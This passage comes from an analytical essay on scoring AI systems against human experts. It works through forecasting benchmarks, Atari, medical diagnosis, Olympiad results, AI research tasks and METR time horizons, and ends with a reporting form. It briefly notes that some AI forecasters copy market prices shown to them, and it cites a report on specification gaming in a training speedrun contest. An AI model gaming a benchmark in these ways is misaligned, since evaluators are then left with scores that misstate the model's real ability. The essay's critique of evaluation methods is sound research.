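The last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Good Judgment argues that a good score earned this way does not measure the model's own forecasting ability.

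As outside evidence, the company cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their advantage on that question was less than 0.01 Brier points, and they would have been penalized a full point if they had been wrong. The backtest began in November 2024, so it can't have covered many more than a dozen decisions.

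### The copier line

A forecaster who copies the market price should serve as a reference, as persistence does in weather forecasting. In August 2026, Dominus calculated what that forecaster would score.

ForecastBench reports results as a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. For market questions,

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

where d is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, 0.0769 at the time. A forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would have d = 0 and an index of 72.26. Nobody saw that price in the prompt, however. The price that forecasters did see was ten days older and less accurate by 0.0076, so copying it would earn

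100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

Dominus calls this the copier line. The published market score is in effect a skill score against the market, but the leaderboard doesn't show which score corresponds to zero skill.

| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's (d) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
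| Copy of the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | about +0.025 | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | about +0.158 | 51.5 |

ForecastBench's own models did little better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the market price. They did much better with the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better.

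Without the correction, two entries beat the market. Cassi leads it by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters lead it by 0.0173 on their 57 questions (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had already singled them out. This argument is sound for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its reference before they had made any forecasts. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it had come top on much of the same data. Cassi is still the winner of a large contest, so its score probably includes some luck.

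The two intervals also show that the market questions provide little evidence about parity. Cassi's advantage over the superforecasters is 0.0047. Because the two sides answered different questions, their errors are roughly independent, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.0124 for the difference. The 90% interval runs from Cassi being 0.025 better to Cassi being 0.016 worse. A deficit of 0.016 would be nearly as large as the superforecasters' entire lead over the market, so these data can't rule out either a large AI lead or the possibility that Cassi's forecasts lack most of what superforecasters add.

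The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mention them in their written explanations. Copying therefore can't explain a score above the copier line for either side. It does explain why scores just below the line look good, particularly because half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. For some highly ranked anonymous entries, between 40% and 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus cautions that a system could also arrive at a forecast that close to the price by its own reasoning.

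Dominus found that the average entry does better relative to the market on questions where the market is less certain. Subtracting the market's score therefore doesn't fully adjust for question difficulty, and a forecaster with more of these uncertain questions would look better than one with fewer. The superforecasters did not benefit from this, and correcting for their mix of questions would raise their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

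Vaticinus Research tested whether adding a forecast improves predictions that already use the market price. In the 2024 round, adding a superforecaster's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9% on average. For standard language models over 25 rounds, the gain was about 0.1%. The human figure comes from 56 questions, and Vaticinus builds forecasting systems itself. It also found a slightly larger gain for specialised systems that do their own research, a group that includes Cassi's, but considered that result fragile.

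### Why the human score fell

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market hadn't changed.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score (C) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score minus the market's (d) | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
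| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The change came entirely from C, which is part of every forecaster's index. As more questions resolved, the market's average error over the whole pool rose by 37%. The superforecasters led the best AI system by 4.5 points in April, but comparing their 75.6 in August with its 75.8 in April would wrongly suggest that AI had been ahead since spring.

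The rise in C can't explain why Cassi overtook the superforecasters, because on any one date it affects both in the same way. Cassi's system first appeared above them on 29 June, probably because it joined the main leaderboard that day. New entries wait 50 days before joining, and the entry's name contains the date 10 May, which is 50 days before 29 June.

Dominus recommends reporting d, which stays fixed once a forecaster's questions have resolved, and drawing the copier line on the leaderboard. Both would be easy because the scoring program already calculates the numbers.

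### Live tests on shared questions

Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid most of these difficulties. AI systems called bots answer the same questions about future events as Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, without seeing the Pros' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on about 200 other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then pooled each side's forecasts.

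For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

using the probabilities each team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie. If the Pros said 60% and the bots 49%, the score is about −20.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
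| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

Metaculus found the Pros far ahead on 93 shared questions in the second quarter of 2025, when every Pro beat every bot. By spring 2026, the gap had almost closed on 99 questions. The newest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, in which the Pros led again, by 0.26 points (p = 0.935).

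The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result but much less precise. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, against 1.8 in spring, so the high p-value doesn't make summer better evidence of parity. Weighting the two seasons by their precision puts the Pros ahead by about 1 point, with a 90% interval from 3.6 points ahead to 1.6 behind. The combined result would have passed an equivalence test if Metaculus had set a margin of 5 points in advance, but a margin of 2 points would have left the question undecided.

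The spring season looks less like a tie if we count the questions each side won. According to Metaculus, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if each side had an even chance of winning each one. The bots made up for this with larger wins. But a count of wins is not a proper score, because a forecaster who is always slightly closer to certainty than a rival will win most questions and lose heavily on the rest. The average score is the better guide here, and Metaculus had used it in earlier seasons.

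Individual Pros also still have an edge over bots, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Pooling bots' forecasts helps only when the individual bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Hatch points out that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment superforecasters, so an AI system that matches the Pros doesn't necessarily match the superforecasters. The questions also resolve within a few months. And the Pros may use AI tools in their research, so their forecasts may not be purely human.

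Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, are weaker evidence. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and in August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares these to "exhibition results" in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The spring contest had over 1,000 human entrants and only about fifty questions, so luck played a large part in who came top. In November, Alexander (2026) cited the Cup and ForecastBench in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". The evidence can reasonably be read as showing that AI equals top human performance, but neither source shows that AI is better.

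### A test that could settle parity

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results by early December. A new round would update the outdated human sample. The comparison would be more conclusive if the AI systems answered the same questions at the same time as the superforecasters.

Hatch has proposed a contest along those lines, with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and has invited the leading AI companies to take part. Good Judgment would prefer continuous forecasting with updates, on questions suggested by decision-makers. Those conditions are sensible, but the organisers would also have to decide which human forecasters to use as the reference. An AI system could match superforecasters who each answer once but lose to a team that debates and revises its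 forecasts, so the contest could include both.

Before the first question opened, the organisers would need to fix the AI versions, the scoring rule and the margin within which the two sides would count as equal. Either all forecasters or none should see the market price, and the results should include the score that copying that price would earn. Publishing a combined human and AI forecast would also show whether the less accurate side still adds useful information. The AIA Forecaster, for example, was less accurate than market prices on a set of actively traded questions, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

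The main obstacle is the number of questions required. If the two sides are truly equal, an equivalence test on the Metaculus scale with a margin of 2 points and 80% power would take about seven seasons with spring's precision, or about 21 with summer's. Seven seasons would be roughly 700 questions. With 16 superforecasters answering each question, that is over 11,000 human forecasts before any updates, and AI systems would improve considerably while the contest ran. A margin of 5 points would need only about 110 questions at spring's precision, so a single large round could establish parity within that wider margin.

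Even with better tests, differences may stay small. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable and people are already close to the limit. If they are right, AI systems will approach the human level and stay near it, and even large contests will keep ending in near ties. De Neufville thinks AI agents still have room to improve, since they can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour and some of their flaws look easy to fix. If a bot team beat the Pros by a clear margin over several seasons, that would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction.

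## Applying the method to tests of medicine, mathematics, games and AI research

Many AI benchmarks report "normalised" scores, which are skill scores that place a system on a scale with human performance marked on it. To interpret one, a reader needs to know what levels of performance zero and one represent.

### Atari games

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. They reported its result on each game as

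normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random. "Human" is the average score of a professional games tester after about two hours of practice at the game. This is the usual skill formula with random play as the reference, except that the tester's score replaces the perfect score. A system that matches the tester scores 1, and a system can score well above 1.

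In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the maximum is 21. Random play averaged −20.7, the tester 9.3 and DQN 18.9.

| Scale | Zero | One | DQN at Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari normalised score | Random play | Tester | 1.32 |
| Skill over random play | Random play | Perfect score | 0.95 |
| Skill over the tester | Tester | Perfect score | 0.82 |

A normalised score, which sets random play at 0 and a human reference at 1, can depend heavily on which human is chosen. In Breakout, random play averaged about 2 points, the human tester 32 and DQN 401, which gives DQN a normalised score of 13.3. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed replacing the tester with the human world record, which is 864 for Breakout. On that scale, the same DQN result scores 0.46 and the tester's scores 0.035.

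The world record isn't a fair comparison either. It is the best game anyone has documented, with no time limit, while DQN's figure is an average over games of at most five minutes. But the tester's 0.035 suggests that players are still beginners after two hours of practice, and beating a beginner isn't enough to show superhuman performance.

Later systems show the same split. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports an average normalised score of about 100 over 57 games, but its system beat the world record in only 24 of them. A few games in which the tester barely improved on random play can dominate such an average, because the system's score is divided by that small improvement.

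### Diagnosing difficult cases

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results, also published in *Science*, for MAI-DxO. This system has a language model act as a panel of physicians who ask questions, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency department admissions, MAI-DxO was right on 80.3% and the physicians on 46.8%.

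Here the experts are the reference and a perfect score is the one, so the skill on the difficult cases is

(83.2 − 36.1) / (100 − 36.1) = 0.74

and on the emergency cases it is 0.63. (Percentages rounded to whole numbers give 0.73 and 0.62.) The system eliminated about three-quarters of the physicians' mistakes on the difficult cases and somewhat under two-thirds on the more typical ones.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences. The physician or AI system then asks questions and orders tests in a text chat. A language model with the full case file reveals only the findings they ask for. If they order a test that the original doctors never ran, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track.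 Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

The 21 physicians in that version were generalists with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not look anything up, partly because the published cases are online. They had no time limit but were told to finish as many cases as possible, and spent 11.8 minutes on each. On average, they diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced a success rate more than four times as high for the AI. In the 2026 study, physicians were right 22% of the time without references and 36% with textbooks and web search, according to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

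| Test | Reference | Reference's accuracy | MAI-DxO | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, 2025 | Average generalist, no references | 19.9% | 85.5% | 0.82 |
| Difficult cases, 2025 | Best of the 21 generalists | 41% | 85.5% | 0.75 |
| Difficult cases, 2025 | The underlying model alone | 78.6% | 85.5% | 0.32 |
| Difficult cases, 2026 | Generalists, no references | 22% | 83.2% | 0.78 |
| Difficult cases, 2026 | Generalists with references | 36.1% | 83.2% | 0.74 |
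| Emergency cases, 2026 | Generalists | 46.8% | 80.3% | 0.63 |

When the physicians were allowed to use references, the headline ratio of the system's accuracy to theirs fell from 3.8 to 2.3, but the system's skill fell only from 0.78 to 0.74. A ratio can look dramatic when the experts' accuracy is near zero, since a system that got 2% right would be "twice as accurate" as experts who got 1%.

Luck can't explain these gaps. In the 2025 test, the AI scored 85.5% on 304 cases, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and the physicians scored 19.9% on 56 of those cases, with a margin of at most about 10 points. Using different sets of cases probably didn't help the AI, since AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended.

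The row for the underlying model matters most to buyers of the system. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt, so the model alone accounted for most of the lead over physicians. One simulated panel raised the score to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, but cut the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. The 85.5% came from pooling several panels. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) likewise reports that, in the 2026 results, accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model and the system adds little on emergency cases.

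About 14 physicians diagnosed each of the 56 cases, but nobody combined their answers. The same data could show how often the most common diagnosis was right. Voting might help even when individual physicians are usually wrong, because their wrong diagnoses are spread over many diseases and the correct one can still get the most votes.

Two stronger references are still missing: specialists, who normally take over cases like these, and physicians using AI. Assigning each case to the right specialist would give away part of the answer, so a fair test would use a team that decides for itself whom to consult. If physicians using AI reached 85% on the difficult cases, the system alone would have a skill of −0.12 against them, and a hospital should keep the physicians in the process.

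Nori and colleagues also point out that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false positives. It is as if Finley had kept records only for days with tornadoes. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they are admissions, so they presumably leave out patients whom doctors sent home.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments, some of which used actual emergency department cases. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with physicians' decisions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

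The verdict also depends on which part of the work testers score. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that language models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider first. The study's main score is the area of the polygon formed by plotting accuracy in five domains of clinical reasoning on the axes of a radar chart. Because that area depends on the products of neighboring scores, one weak domain lowers it more than it would lower an average. If the axes are evenly spaced and a model scores 0.9 in four domains and 0.4 in the fifth, its average is 0.8, but its polygon fills only 63% of the chart.

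### Perfect scores in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, so nobody can score more than 42. AFP reported in July 2026 that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV.

The AI systems therefore outscored 659 contestants and tied with seven. Against those seven, the skill formula gives (42 − 42)/(42 − 42), or 0/0, which is undefined. The test can't show whether the AI systems are slightly better than the best contestants, far better or slightly worse.

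Suppose one contestant can fully solve 99% of problems at this level and another can solve 90%, so the second fails ten times as often. The first has a 94% chance of solving all six problems in an Olympiad and the second has a 53% chance, so both would get a perfect score of 42 in about half of all Olympiads. Telling them apart takes more problems or harder ones. Over 30 problems, their chances of a perfect score would be 74% and 4%.

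A comparison with Olympiad contestants also supports only a limited claim. They are among the world's best secondary school mathematics students, not professional mathematicians, and they work in two sessions of four and a half hours. Anyone who claims that an AI system matched them should state how long the system had, how many solutions it tried and who marked them.

Errors in an answer key can make the highest possible score lower than 100%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, makes this point about SWE-bench, a programming benchmark on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. He mentions that about 6% of the labels in part of ImageNet, a standard set of test images, are wrong or ambiguous. If a flawless system were marked wrong on those 6%, it would score 94%. If experts scored 88%, the usual formula would give the system a skill of 0.5, even though no higher score was possible.

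Open problems have no such ceiling. If an AI system proves a theorem that no one had proved before, it has done better on that theorem than every mathematician who tried to prove it. To calculate a success rate, testers would also need to know how many problems the system tried and failed to solve.

### Rediscovering a research method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The scale has the same form as the Atari score:

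share of gain = (agent's method − old method) / (human method − old method)

The score is zero for matching the method the human researchers started from and one for matching the method they invented. If the old method took 100 hours to train a model and the new one took 80, a score of 0.15 would mean training it in 97 hours.

A score of 0.15 doesn't mean that the agent is 15% as good as a researcher. The scale includes the human method because it worked, and leaves out any researchers who spent months on the same problem and found nothing. If ten teams had tried and only one had succeeded, with no gain for the other nine, the average human score would be 0.1, below GPT-5.6 Sol's. A claim about researchers in general would require several of them to attempt the task with the same budget and without knowing the answer. Epoch's result does show that neither agent could replace the people who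 made this discovery.

Two newer models already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that the scale measures both the ability to think of a method and the ability to make it work.

Both ends of such a scale can move. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gives agents a contest in which they must train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The public leaderboard accepts its tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but under the company's stricter check the same method needs 3,290. The latest record claim is 2,600. An agent that reached 3,000 steps would score

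(3,290 − 3,000) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 0.42

or 0.38 with the leaderboard's baseline. If someone then lowered the record to 2,500, the 0.42 would fall to 0.37. Publishing the number of steps avoids this problem. The agents in this contest also know that a better method exists, which the people who set the records could only hope.

A poorly tuned baseline sets the zero point of a skill score too low. In a similar contest on image recognition, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* attributes most of the gains by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to shortening the training run from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Adjusting one setting is useful, but it isn't a new idea, and the gain would have been smaller against an already tuned baseline, which is the equivalent of the post-processed ensemble in weather forecasting. The contest measured each solution 200 times,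 and averaging those runs reduces the random error of a single run by a factor of about 14.

Much research has no agreed metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgment among the agents' weaknesses and announces plans to repeat these "shadow evaluations" regularly. More evaluations would help, because two questions are very few. Authors may also favor answers that resemble their own. The alternative, collecting reports of AI's contributions to research, has the opposite bias. METR (2026) warns that such reports favor successes and are hard to compare with human effort.

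### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, has no perfect score. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR had each agent attempt every task about eight times. It then fitted a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Agents' 80% success horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and 23% of 440-minute tasks.

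METR collected over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of under a minute, but failed far more often on longer ones. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates. In January 2026 it revised the scale and enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It had measured human times for few of the longest tasks, so the top of the scale, where the strongest agents now are, consists mostly of estimates.

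METR trusts the growth rate more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI lengthens every agent's horizon. It estimates that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. But the rate also depends on the tasks. For models from 2024, the doubling time was 143 days on METR's own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. METR suspects that the time estimates for SWE-bench are too low for easy tasks, since they assume an engineer who already knows the code.

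An error in a task's listed time can distort the measured rate of progress. In a hypothetical case, agents progress in one year from a task that really takes 20 minutes to one that takes 60, so their horizon triples and the doubling time is 230 days. If testers had listed the easier task at 5 minutes, the horizon would appear to grow twelvefold, with a doubling time of 102 days.

### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

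Forecast verification depends on conditions that tests of AI often lack, the most basic of which is climatology. Every weather station has a history that provides a sensible, easy-to-compute reference forecast, but there is no average research project to submit in place of a real one. Sometimes testers can build a substitute, which in medicine could be the most common diagnosis for the patient's complaint. Nori and colleagues also ran an "instant answer" version of MAI-DxO that diagnosed from the opening summary alone, a good reference for measuring how much the questions and tests add. Where no substitute exists, percentages from different benchmarks have no common zero point, and averaging them can create false skill, just as pooling two climates does.

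Weather forecasting also provides many more test cases. A year of twice-daily forecasts gives over 700 comparisons at every location, while the Olympiad has six problems and Epoch's scores came from a single task. A few cases can be enough to detect a large difference. If an AI system and an expert were equally good, the AI system would have only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five of five independent tasks. But five tasks can establish only that one side is better on tasks like those five.

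Test designers choose their tasks, whereas weather services have to forecast every day. The choice can favor either AI or people. METR points out that benchmark makers often keep the tasks that current models fail, which makes AI look worse relative to people than it is. Choosing tasks that a program can score probably has the opposite effect. METR rated its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. So the rate of improvement may carry over to real work even if the level of performance doesn't.

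People use a mathematics benchmark to judge whether a system can do mathematics, but its score can change considerably when someone paraphrases the questions or changes the names in them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) raises this problem, which weather forecasters hardly have because the temperature they predict is what people want to know. Combining many benchmarks averages out their separate errors, but not the errors they share, such as those caused by leaked questions. Kearns found that the statistical models psychologists use to extract abilities from human test scores mostly measured the language models' size rather than their abilities.

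Tests often have to rely on human or AI judgment to decide which answers are correct. In the 2025 diagnosis test, the grader was o3, the same model that powered the best version of MAI-DxO. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 112 diagnoses, half made by the AI and half by the doctors it was tested against. They disagreed with o3 on five, and thought it had marked four of those too strictly. Errors at that rate could decide a contest with a two-point lead, but they hardly matter here because the lead was over 60 points.

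Kulveit and colleagues object to testing AI against people, because most AI systems will work with people. They cite a study in which people and AI together appraised medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. They also cite a study which found that making an AI more accurate can make its team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. They would keep tests of AI alone, which a driverless car clearly needs. But their objection seems correct for a diagnostic system that advises physicians, where the most useful comparison is between the physicians' accuracy before and after they see its advice.

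### A reporting form

Testers can complete this form down to "Margin" before they see any scores. The example is the 2025 diagnosis test.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | System, experts, task and score in one sentence | MAI-DxO diagnoses difficult published cases correctly more often than generalist physicians |
| System | Version, tools, number of attempts, any correction | o3 in several simulated panels, pooled |
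| Experts | Number, qualifications, and whether the score is average, best or pooled | 21 generalists, median 12 years' experience, average score |
| Conditions | Time, tools and help on each side | Same chat interface, no time limit; physicians barred from looking things up |
| Other references | Cheap alternatives, the underlying model, experts using AI | o3 alone; no specialists or physicians using AI |
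| Cases | Source, number, selection and what is missing | 304 consecutive journal cases, no healthy patients |
| Matching | Cases both sides answered, and the rule for missing answers | 56 shared cases; headline AI score uses all 304 |
| Information cutoff | What each side could have seen of the answers | Most of the 56 cases published after training ended |
| Truth | Who grades, whether they know the source, and how often they err | o3 against the published diagnosis; 5 disagreements in 112 checks |
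| Scale | Measure, zero, one and highest attainable score | Share graded 4 or 5; zero is the average physician, one is every case correct |
| Margin | Smallest difference that matters to users | None set |
| Raw scores | Both sides, with 95% intervals | 85.5% (about ±4 points) and 19.9% (at most about ±10) |
| Skill | Against every reference | 0.82 over the average physician, 0.32 over o3 alone |
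| Value | Costs, kinds of error, and whether combining both sides helps | Tests cost $7,184 per case, against $2,963 for physicians; false positives and combined accuracy unmeasured |
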